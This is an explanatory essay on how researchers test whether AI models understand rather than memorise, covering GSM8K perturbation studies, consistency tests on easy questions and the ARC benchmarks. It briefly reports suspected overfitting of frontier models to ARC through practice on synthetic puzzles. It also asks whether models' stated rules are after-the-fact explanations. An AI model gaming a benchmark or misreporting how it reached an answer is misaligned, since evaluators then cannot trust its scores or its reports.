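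The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes this a general requirement, which she calls severity. If a method was practically incapable of finding flaws in a claim, the claim's agreement with the data is poor evidence for it. In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), Mayo discusses work by Bowers and colleagues, who argue that many reported similarities between networks and human vision fail even this minimal standard. In a comment on her article, Bowers describes a more severe test of Centaur, a short-term memory task in which it could often recall 256 digits, while people manage about seven.

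The likelihood ratio expresses the same idea as a number:

P(fit | understanding) / P(fit | no understanding)

Multiplying the odds that a model understands something by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the fit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of understanding starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the model then fits its training data perfectly. A model that understood would always do so, while a flexible model without understanding would do so 98% of the time. The ratio is 1.00/0.98, or about 1.02, so the chance rises from 20% to 20.3%.

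Suppose the same model now takes a demanding new test, which it would pass 80% of the time with understanding and 5% of the time without. A pass is 16 times as likely with understanding as without (0.80/0.05), so it would raise the odds of understanding to 4 to 1, and the chance from 20% to 80%. A failure would lower the chance to about 5%. The increase after a pass depends heavily on the 5% figure. If a shortcut also works on the new test, a model without understanding might pass 60% of the time, and a pass would raise the chance only to 25%.

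The random-label experiment helps estimate the lower term in the ratio, the probability that a network would score well without learning anything general. This probability is close to 1 for training accuracy, because networks trained on random labels still scored 100% or nearly so. It is close to 0 for test accuracy, since Inception scored at chance when it could only memorise. Inception's 85.75% test accuracy after training on true labels is therefore overwhelming evidence that it learned something general about the photographs. It is much weaker evidence that the network recognises ships by their shape, because a network that relied on the surrounding water might score nearly as well.

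### Twenty models and one source

Even a good score on new data may not identify the right model if researchers first adjust every candidate to the data. Researchers who study human vision commonly fit networks to people's responses this way, and often treat the best predictor as the best model of the underlying process. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether this procedure identifies the right model when that model is already known.

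Avitan and Golan started with 4.5 million human judgments from a task in which people see photographs of three objects and pick the odd one out. They fitted twenty vision networks to these judgments, using a matrix of adjustable weights to mix each network's internal features, and made each network's answers as variable as people's. Then they used one network, the source, to generate artificial answers. They fitted each of the twenty networks, including the source, from scratch to some of these answers and tested it on the rest. If the procedure is sound, the source should predict those answers best. They ran 600 simulations for each amount of data, using every network in turn as the source.

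The procedure identified the source less than half the time with 100,000 training answers, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million, compared with 5% for guessing. One network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, repeatedly came out as the best predictor of answers that other networks had generated. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help. Restricting the adjustments made the source easier to identify, but it also made the networks worse at predicting real human judgments.

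This happened because the adjustments had made networks with different internal features behave too much alike. Ordinary overfitting does not explain it, since the test used new pictures. Prediction still narrows the candidates considerably, as nearly 80% is far better than 5%. The exact figures apply only to this task and set of networks. Real studies face a further difficulty because the process in people's heads is not among the candidates. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing pictures on which the models disagree. In the likelihood ratio, this lowers the probability that a wrong model predicts well.

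### Able to memorise, but not only memorising

A model flexible enough to memorise random labels can still learn patterns that hold beyond its training data. The Inception design that could memorise 50,000 meaningless labels also classified most new photographs correctly when trained on true labels. Similarly, the polynomial can fit any fourth point, but it gives a straight line when the points lie on one.

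Flexibility also has limits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style language models on random sequences and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. If that rate holds for larger models, one with 8 billion weights can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on around 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times as much, so it cannot have memorised most of that text. The answers to a benchmark of 10,000 questions with four options each come to only 20,000 bits, which would take up fewer than 6,000 weights at the same rate. Saying that a model can fit "almost any pattern" is therefore an exaggeration for its whole training text, but not for the answers to a test.

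Morris and colleagues found that their models, when trained on real text, began to generalise once the data exceeded what they could store. One possible reason is that a model without room for each example has to use what the examples have in common. But lack of room cannot be the only reason, as Song and Ye (2026) showed in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* They trained small networks on division in modular (clock) arithmetic and measured how many passes through the data each network needed to learn the general rule, and how many it needed to memorise an equally large set of random answers.

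Some networks had room to memorise the data but learned the rule straight away, and in these networks memorising was slower than learning the rule. According to Song and Ye's fitted curve, memorising takes about 3,100 passes when the data fill half of a network's capacity, but only 21 when they fill a twentieth. Larger networks therefore tended to memorise first and generalise later, as the clock-addition network did. The network size at which memorising became faster than learning the rule only roughly matched the size at which this delay appeared, and the networks were tiny and trained on one kind of task. Still, the results suggest that what a network learns depends partly on which solution training reaches first, as well as on which ones it has room for.

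### The preference for simple solutions

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the random-label result never required a new theory of learning. In his view, a model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still generalise if it is biased towards the simpler of the solutions that fit.

Return to the four points on the line *y* = *x*. For any number *c*, the curve

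*y* = *x* + *c*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)(*x* − 4)

passes through all of them and predicts 5 + 24*c* at *x* = 5, which could be anything. Wilson adds a penalty that increases with the power of *x*. If *w*ⱼ is the coefficient of *x*ʲ, the total penalty is the sum of *γ*ʲ*w*ⱼ², where *γ* is greater than 1. With *γ* = 2, the straight line costs 2 and the curve with *c* = 1 costs 11,094. The cheapest of these curves is almost straight and predicts about 5.2. The penalty does not forbid the others, so the model can still use them if the data require it. Wilson shows that a polynomial of degree 150 with such a penalty describes simple data sensibly and also fits pure noise perfectly, much as Zhang and colleagues' networks did with true and random labels.

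Those networks generalised without an explicit penalty, so their bias towards simple functions must come from elsewhere. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes one explanation, in which common network designs are heavily skewed towards simple functions before training. It connects this skew with redundancy in the weights: a simple function takes up an exponentially larger share of the possible weight settings than a complicated one. In support of a similar view, Wilson cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until a network fit its training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as ones trained in the usual way.

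Simplicity also changes what a good fit is worth. Suppose that a trained network fits all 50,000 CIFAR10 labels and that someone can compress it into 10,000 bits. There are fewer than 2^10,001 descriptions of that length or shorter, but about 2^166,000 ways to label the photographs. The chance that any network so short would fit a random labelling is practically zero, so the labels must contain real regularities that the network has captured. Wilson uses a theorem that makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

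error on new data ≤ training error + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*)

where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest description of the network and *n* is the number of training examples. For the compressed network, with *δ* = 0.05, the added term is 26 percentage points. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels needs at least 166,000 bits, which pushes the added term above 100 points and leaves no guarantee at all. Unlike the older ceilings, this one distinguishes the two cases. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used a related method to guarantee an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR10 for a model with millions of weights.

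Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, do not think this settles the question, because the length of a description depends on the language used to write it. They know of no theorem that simpler individual models generalise better whatever the language. Guarantees like Wilson's are useful only if the networks that fit real data have short descriptions in the chosen language, which is a substantial assumption about the data. The guarantee for a particular compressed network still holds, but it doesn't explain why photographs and the labels people give them suit the functions that networks tend to learn. Wilson considers it an open question why larger networks seem more strongly biased towards simple solutions.

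Which kind of simplicity matters is also unsettled. One candidate is the overall size of the weights, since the standard training method for linear models tends to find the smallest weights that fit. Zhang and colleagues tested this measure on handwritten digits. When they changed how the images were processed before training, the size of the weights rose from 220 to 390, yet the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

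These guarantees assume that new examples come from the same source as the training data, which is the more serious limitation for the question of understanding. A simple rule that works on such examples may still be a shortcut. Mayo describes an experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which people and networks learned to classify objects whose category depended on how their parts were arranged, such as one part being above another. When the experimenters kept the parts but changed the arrangement, people typically changed their answer and the networks did not. The parts alone had been enough to predict the labels during training, so a high training score could not have shown whether a learner was using the arrangement.

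## School mathematics and easy questions: what happens when test items are changed

Bowers and colleagues found out what their networks were using by changing the objects after training. Other researchers have tried the same approach on language models, often with school mathematics. They usually start with GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 word problems from OpenAI. In a typical problem, a man sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver has to work out how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624). Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that even the largest language models of the time did poorly on these problems. By June 2024, the best models were scoring over 95%.

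### New questions of the same kind

GSM8K had been on the web for most of that time, so contamination could explain some of the rise. To find out how much, Zhang, Da and colleagues paid people to write a replacement test, GSM1k, without help from language models (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). They threw out problems on which a second person reached a different answer, then picked 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

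The comparison works only if the new GSM1k problems are no harder than the old GSM8K ones. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other people had 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, and solved an average of 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k.

Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Scores fell consistently for Microsoft's Phi models and most models from the French company Mistral, but hardly at all for the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it, though the link was loose. Developers can also inflate a score without leaked test questions by training on problems written in the style of the test, as *TinyGSM* (2023) did to get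 a small model to 81.5%.

Even the models whose scores fell on the new problems did more than reproduce memorized answers. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved over half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and it seems unlikely that the company had kept test questions out of the training data for its largest model alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore lean towards the view that a strong enough model learns elementary reasoning even if its training data included test questions.

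### New names, new numbers and extra clauses

A fresh test can show that a score is inflated, but not which kind of change to the questions lowers it. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. In one of the originals, a child has 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls. The number of balls is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9), or 14. The template also allows a version with 60 blocks, 45 animals, 30 rings and 250 toys, where the same steps give 115 balls.

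Mirzadeh and colleagues also made some problems longer. In one, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. The longest version adds a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, which changes the answer to $18.

A final set of questions included an added clause that was supposed to have no effect on the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190. Two of the models, o1-mini and Llama3-8B, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

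The following scores, in per cent, are for four of the 25 models.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. The results with two extra clauses are weak evidence for this, because a longer problem gives people as well as models more chances to go wrong, and o1-preview handled the extra clauses well. The other two kinds of change are more interesting because they should not make a problem harder for someone who understands it.

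### Were the altered questions harder?

The new numbers did make some problems harder. The template for the toy problem requires between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, so it cannot reproduce the original answer of 14. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) measured how often two of the models made mistakes in plain addition. It used these error rates to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the toy problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original ones, but only 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point difference is not far below the 5.9 points the model lost across the whole test. For Llama3-8B, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points, and that model's score had not fallen. The estimates roughly match the changes in both models' scores, but they are based on a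 single template.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and confirmed that the altered problems contained larger numbers overall. Only 8 of the 20 models did significantly worse on them, and in half of those the effect was no longer significant after an adjustment for the size of the numbers. With one model, phi-2, the drop disappeared when it wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to the computer. For two others, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except that the models were repeating learned patterns. (A drop that isn't significant may still be real, since there were only 100 original problems to compare with.)

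Chance could explain another result that struck Mirzadeh and colleagues, which was how much a model's score varied across the 50 sets of 100 questions. Gemma2-9B's best score was more than 12 points above its worst, and its scores had a reported standard deviation of 3 points. If a model had a 79% chance of solving each problem, luck alone would give its scores a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.79 × 0.21), or about 4 points.

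In reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues rejected the idea of treating each problem as a coin toss. They argued that someone should solve either every renamed version of a problem or none, depending on whether they understand it, so changing the names should barely affect the score. Gemma2-9B, however, failed some renamed versions of problems it had solved. Even a model that knows the method would fail this standard if it made occasional mistakes. But the standard suggests checking whether errors keep falling on the same questions, which is a better test than the average score.

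### Were the irrelevant clauses irrelevant?

Ambiguity might explain a drop from 94.9% to 63.1%, but luck and larger numbers can't. If a question includes the detail that five kiwis were small, a reader could reasonably suspect that those five don't count.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested this in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. On all 945, accuracy fell by almost the same amount as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. On the problems with those clauses, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. The original study also tested GPT-4o, so the difference must come from the choice of questions, not from progress since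 2024.

The selection was strict, however. One rejected clause said that the items had been on sale for €12 the month before, which a careful reader would probably ignore. Letting a language model decide which clauses are fair also risks circularity, because it may reject exactly the ones that mislead language models. When Opus 4.6 did the sorting instead, it kept about three times as many clauses and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero, but Opus 4.6 is also a language model, so the risk remains.

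Ambiguity also can't explain every mistake in the original study. One problem gives the current prices of some school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The right answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. Ambiguity probably explains much of the 2024 result, but some of the errors look like the kind Mirzadeh and colleagues described, in which a phrase about a percentage triggered a calculation that the question didn't call for.

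### Humanity's First Exam

By the end of the year, the models in the March rerun were no longer among the strongest. The closest evidence on the models that had overtaken them comes from a test with pictures as well as text. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill but differ in their names, order or layout.

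Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, deliberately chose questions that models of the time got wrong. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries and the failure would strike people as absurd. Each variant also had to cause at least one failure. Four people then attempted each original without a calculator or other tools, and if fewer than three solved it, the team dropped the whole family, meaning the original and its variants. After a further check for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, 136 of the 315 families remained.

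On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of the 18 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell from 68.7% on a single try to 18.6% on the stricter measure.

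### The arithmetic of consistency

Such a drop does not by itself show that a model lacks a concept. If a model has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly and every error is a random slip, it has a 0.97⁵, or 86%, chance of getting five answers in a row right. Its chance of getting 16 in a row right is 0.97¹⁶, or only 61%.

The best models did much better than that, so their errors cannot all be independent slips. A model might instead always fail the same 3% of questions and always answer the rest correctly. Repeating a question would then not lower its score, and it would get a whole family right whenever none of the family's four questions was among the 3%. The probability of this is 0.97⁴, or 89%, if the failed questions are scattered at random, and 97% if they are bunched together so that whole families fail.

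| Where a model with 97% accuracy makes its errors | Chance of 16 correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| At random, on any try | 61% |
| Always on the same questions, scattered among families | 89% |
| Always on the same whole families | 97% |
| Measured average for the five best models | 85.8% |

The measured figure is closest to the second case. The best models mostly fail the same questions again and again, but they usually get the variants right. (Weaker models slip more. Across all 18, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six of its recorded tries, and half from questions that it failed only sometimes.)

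A model that lacks a concept should have trouble with every question that depends on it. Kelly and colleagues found little sign of this pattern. Failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others, and among the twelve best models, most families with any errors had them in just one question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models got it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three questions combined. Something about that variant causes models from three different companies to fail, but it can hardly be the idea that all four questions share.

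The errors often seem to be visual. Kelly and colleagues had a language model sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A second model put the share at 72%, but people only spot-checked the labels. Many answers were nearly right, such as a count that was off by one. Extra reasoning did little to reduce visual errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its score for 16 correct answers rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. A model may be able to count but still fail to perceive the objects accurately, as with the letters in "strawberry".

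A smaller group of errors fits Burr's complaint much better. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the one it was given, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had been changed. These errors make up less than 1% of all the answers in the study, but that share depends on how many questions contained a false premise or an altered puzzle, so it doesn't show how often models make these errors on such questions.

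People fall for them too. Asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people who tried the question named a real treaty. On the originals in the final test, people were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' scores on the full set, even though a question was kept only if at least three of the four people got it right. Before that filter, the figure was 80.3%. Nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated tries, so there is no human result to compare with the 85.8%. If human errors were independent, a person with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 out of 16 only 21% of the time, but people's errors presumably cluster too. People and models also had trouble with different kinds of original question, as people did best on the visual ones, where models did worst.

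Kelly and colleagues chose the questions in a way that limits what the scores show. Some model had answered each question wrongly at least once, so an error rate of 3% is probably higher than these models would show on a random sample of easy questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished writing, so it did not write the questions to catch those 16 in particular. But it later used answers from models in the study to help decide which questions to remove, and in some families of questions it dropped the variant that models got right most often. Newer models may also share the weaknesses of older ones. The choice of questions also affects the 73%. Well over half of the questions include a picture, partly because pictures reliably made the earlier models fail.

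## ARC puzzles: a benchmark built to resist memorisation

Altered questions can reveal that a model did well because it had memorised the originals. The AI researcher François Chollet wanted a test on which memorisation would be useless from the start. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

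Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills over some range of tasks. Suppose two programs play a new board game equally well, one after a hundred practice games and the other after ten million. They would do equally well in a tournament, but Chollet would call the first more intelligent. To measure intelligence in this sense, we have to allow for what the system knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how far the new task is from that practice.

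In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about this definition, one speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence is efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. That weaker claim is enough here, because a system that works out a rule from three examples did not learn it by fitting thousands, unless it had already seen thousands elsewhere.

### A puzzle and its solution

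Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1), consists of puzzles made of coloured squares. Each puzzle has a few demonstrations, typically three, that show a grid before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and draw the "after" version of a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. Guessing won't solve most puzzles, since even a 3 × 3 answer can be coloured in a billion ways. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas of objects, small numbers and simple geometry that children typically have before the age of four.

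One puzzle, from a simpler collection called ConceptARC, shows several coloured shapes at different heights. In each demonstration, the highest and lowest shapes disappear and the rest stay where they are. A solver might guess that the smallest shapes disappear, but that rule doesn't fit all the demonstrations. To solve the puzzle, the solver copies the new grid without its highest and lowest shapes.

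### From 20% to 87.5%

ARC-AGI-1 makes memorisation difficult because every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering one puzzle helps little with the next. Each puzzle also has too few demonstrations for a system to pick up statistical regularities. Chollet published 800 of the first 1,000 puzzles and kept the other 200 private for testing.

ARC resisted memorisation for several years. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best of 913 teams in a 2020 contest solved only about 20% of the private puzzles. The winning program tried combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the demonstrations. In Chollet's terms, some of its skill came from knowledge its programmers had built in. Early language models also did poorly. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4 did much worse than people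 even on the simpler ConceptARC puzzles. The best contest entry of 2024 reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a network trains briefly on a puzzle's demonstrations before answering.

In December 2024, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, scored 87.5% on 100 new puzzles. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle, or almost half a million dollars for all 100. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough.

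### Longer rules and practice puzzles

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complicated. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence, or work out what a symbol stands for. People spend about 300 seconds on a puzzle, up from about 30 in the first version. The extra steps also greatly increase the computation needed for blind search. With 100 operations to choose from, there are 100 one-step programs but 100 million four-step ones.

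The foundation wanted puzzles that people could solve without training. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that between two and ten people tried each puzzle and at least two of them solved it. The puzzles were not necessarily easy for everyone.

The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, with a small model trained partly on artificial puzzles. Commercial models did better but cost more. In December of that year ARC Prize (2025) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% and a system that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers at 54%. A year later, four contest teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, and the best scored 91.25%, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). (Contest entries run offline on private puzzles. Commercial models get a separate set, because sending puzzles to a company's servers carries some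 risk of a leak.)

ARC Prize believes that some of this progress comes from frontier models overfitting to the first two versions, not from better reasoning. This could happen without anyone leaking a private puzzle. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the ARC format and solve them, then check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles. A private puzzle would still be new, but it would resemble so many practice puzzles that the model would have little left to work out. This would violate Chollet's condition that the solver has not practised elsewhere.

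The published evidence for this is thin. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of digits without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's reasoning included the phrase "Target is Green (3)", the correct ARC colour for that digit. This is strong evidence that the training data contained ARC material, which is unsurprising because hundreds of the puzzles are public. It does not show that Google trained the model on millions of artificial puzzles. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the overfitting is deliberate, or how much it raises scores. They also think the models have made real progress, because the models can now adapt to puzzles fairly different from anything in their training data.

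CompressARC, a very small network with only 76,000 weights, starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It searches for the shortest description of the puzzle, an extreme form of the preference for simple solutions that Wilson relies on. Chollet and colleagues report that it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. That is far below o3's score, but it cannot have come from training on practice puzzles.

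### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. There are no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels.

The designers tried to make the games unlike existing ones and unlike each other, so that it would be harder to prepare by practising on similar material. They checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, which would mean the games were probably too similar. They also ran random players for up to a million moves to make sure that luck would not get anyone through the levels after the first. The score depends on how many actions a player takes, which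 penalises trying everything. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), a score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as a human baseline.

The score still falls short of the full efficiency that Chollet defined in 2019, because it leaves out the reasoning between moves and the training before the game. Two models that made the same moves would get the same score, even if one had practised on a million similar games and the other had never seen one. The score measures efficient learning only if the games are as new to the model as the designers intended.

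Frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored below 1% at first. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 runs by these two models. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%.

Much of the remaining difficulty turned out to come from limited memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

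ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while a "provider adapter" preserves its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% respectively in the results released in December, and Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%.

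The adapter gives a model no information about the games. The 30-point difference for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore suggests that the standard score understates what the model can work out when it keeps its earlier reasoning. Some other harnesses give models more help. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's mechanics as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. This raised scores on the public games to about 99%, but people had supplied the strategy. GPT-6 Astra did something similar without being given that strategy. On ARC Prize's harnesses, it wrote down game mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand.

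Contest entries, which have to run on limited hardware, also improved. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that tests its guesses about a game with short runs of moves and keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without adjusting any weights on the test games, so whatever it learned about them had to be in its files and the text it was processing. ARC Prize is planning a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

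### The rules behind right answers

A score still doesn't show which rule a model used to get an answer, so Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute had models state their rules. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since overtaken, on all 480 ConceptARC puzzles. The puzzles cover 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "above and below".

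The models did the puzzles once as images and once as text, with a digit for each colour (0 for black, 1 for blue and so on). Most ARC tests of language models use this code. Each model had to give a grid and the rule behind it. Beger and colleagues then sorted the rules by hand. A rule was "intended" if it used the concept the designers had in mind, "unintended" if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and "incorrect" if it did not fit the demonstrations. Four people who independently sorted a sample of 192 rules agreed about 85% of the time.

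The following results, in per cent, are for models that could also run Python code. "Other rule" is the share of a model's right answers that came with an unintended or incorrect rule.

| Model | Text: right grid | Text: other rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | about 27 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | about 27 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | about 19 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

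People, who saw the puzzles as images, drew the right grid 73% of the time, slightly less often than o3 did from text. But only about 7% of people's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. Mitchell puts the share of right answers that came with the intended rule at about 70% for models and about 90% for people.

The figure for people depends on how one treats the rules that were unclear or missing, which accounted for about 19% of people's right answers. Leaving them out gives 74 intended rules out of 81, or 91%. If all of these answers relied on unintended or incorrect rules, such rules would account for 26% of people's right answers, about the same as for o3. That is unlikely, since people can describe an intended rule vaguely, but it makes the size of the gap uncertain.

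Gemini gave an unintended rule for the puzzle with the disappearing shapes. The rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour code, so that a blue shape (1) came before a red one (2) of the same size, and then remove the first two. This fitted all the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

In another puzzle, Claude used the colours' number codes and got the right answer. The task was to return the middle colour in a strip. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by code and return the second, or the only one if there is just one. On a strip of blue, red and green (codes 1, 2 and 3), this gives red, which is in the middle. If the strip is red, blue and green instead, the middle colour is blue, but Claude's rule still gives red.

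People could not have used these rules, because they never saw the digits. Perhaps they would have used similar ones if they had, but Beger and colleagues did not test people on the text version. They reply that they are challenging the inference from a high score on the text version to humanlike abstraction, and their results do undermine that inference. The results are weaker evidence that models are less capable of abstraction than people, because the two groups saw the puzzles in different forms.

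### Right rules and wrong drawings

With images, by contrast, accuracy understated how well the models grasped the rules. All three stated the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the puzzles but drew the right grid for 5.8%, so it must have drawn the wrong grid for at least three-quarters of the puzzles whose rule it stated correctly.

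The models often misjudged the size of the grid. Running code raised o3's accuracy on images from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because it could use image-processing software to read the squares. Like the visual errors that Kelly and colleagues found on easy questions, many of these failures seem to come from misreading the image rather than lacking the concept. Gemini found the intended rule in almost a quarter of the puzzles, although its image scores alone would suggest that it could hardly do them at all.

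### Did the models use the rules they stated?

These conclusions assume that a stated rule reflects how the model produced its grid. A model could instead find the answer another way and then make up a plausible explanation. In over 90% of the cases Beger and colleagues examined, the grid followed the stated rule, whether the answer was right or wrong.

When a model's rule and grid are both correct, their agreement is little evidence that the model used the rule to produce the grid, because a correct rule and a correct grid will match however the model found them. Wrong answers are better evidence. If the model gives an odd rule and produces the particular wrong grid it implies, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The rule and the grid then probably have a common origin, though the model may have produced the grid first and described it afterwards.

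The agreement also can't have been exact in every case. Many of Gemini's image results pair the intended rule with a wrong grid, so Beger and colleagues presumably counted a grid as following its rule if it was a recognisable attempt, such as one with the wrong dimensions. That is reasonable, but it means the 90% figure depends partly on judgment.

Shuffling the colour codes would be a more direct test. If a model relies on the order of the codes, its answers should change when blue becomes 7 and red becomes 4. A model that looks for the top and bottom shapes should still give the same answer. Beger and colleagues' preliminary experiments on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 suggest that models have overfitted to the standard code, which makes it more plausible that the rules about digits describe what the models actually did.

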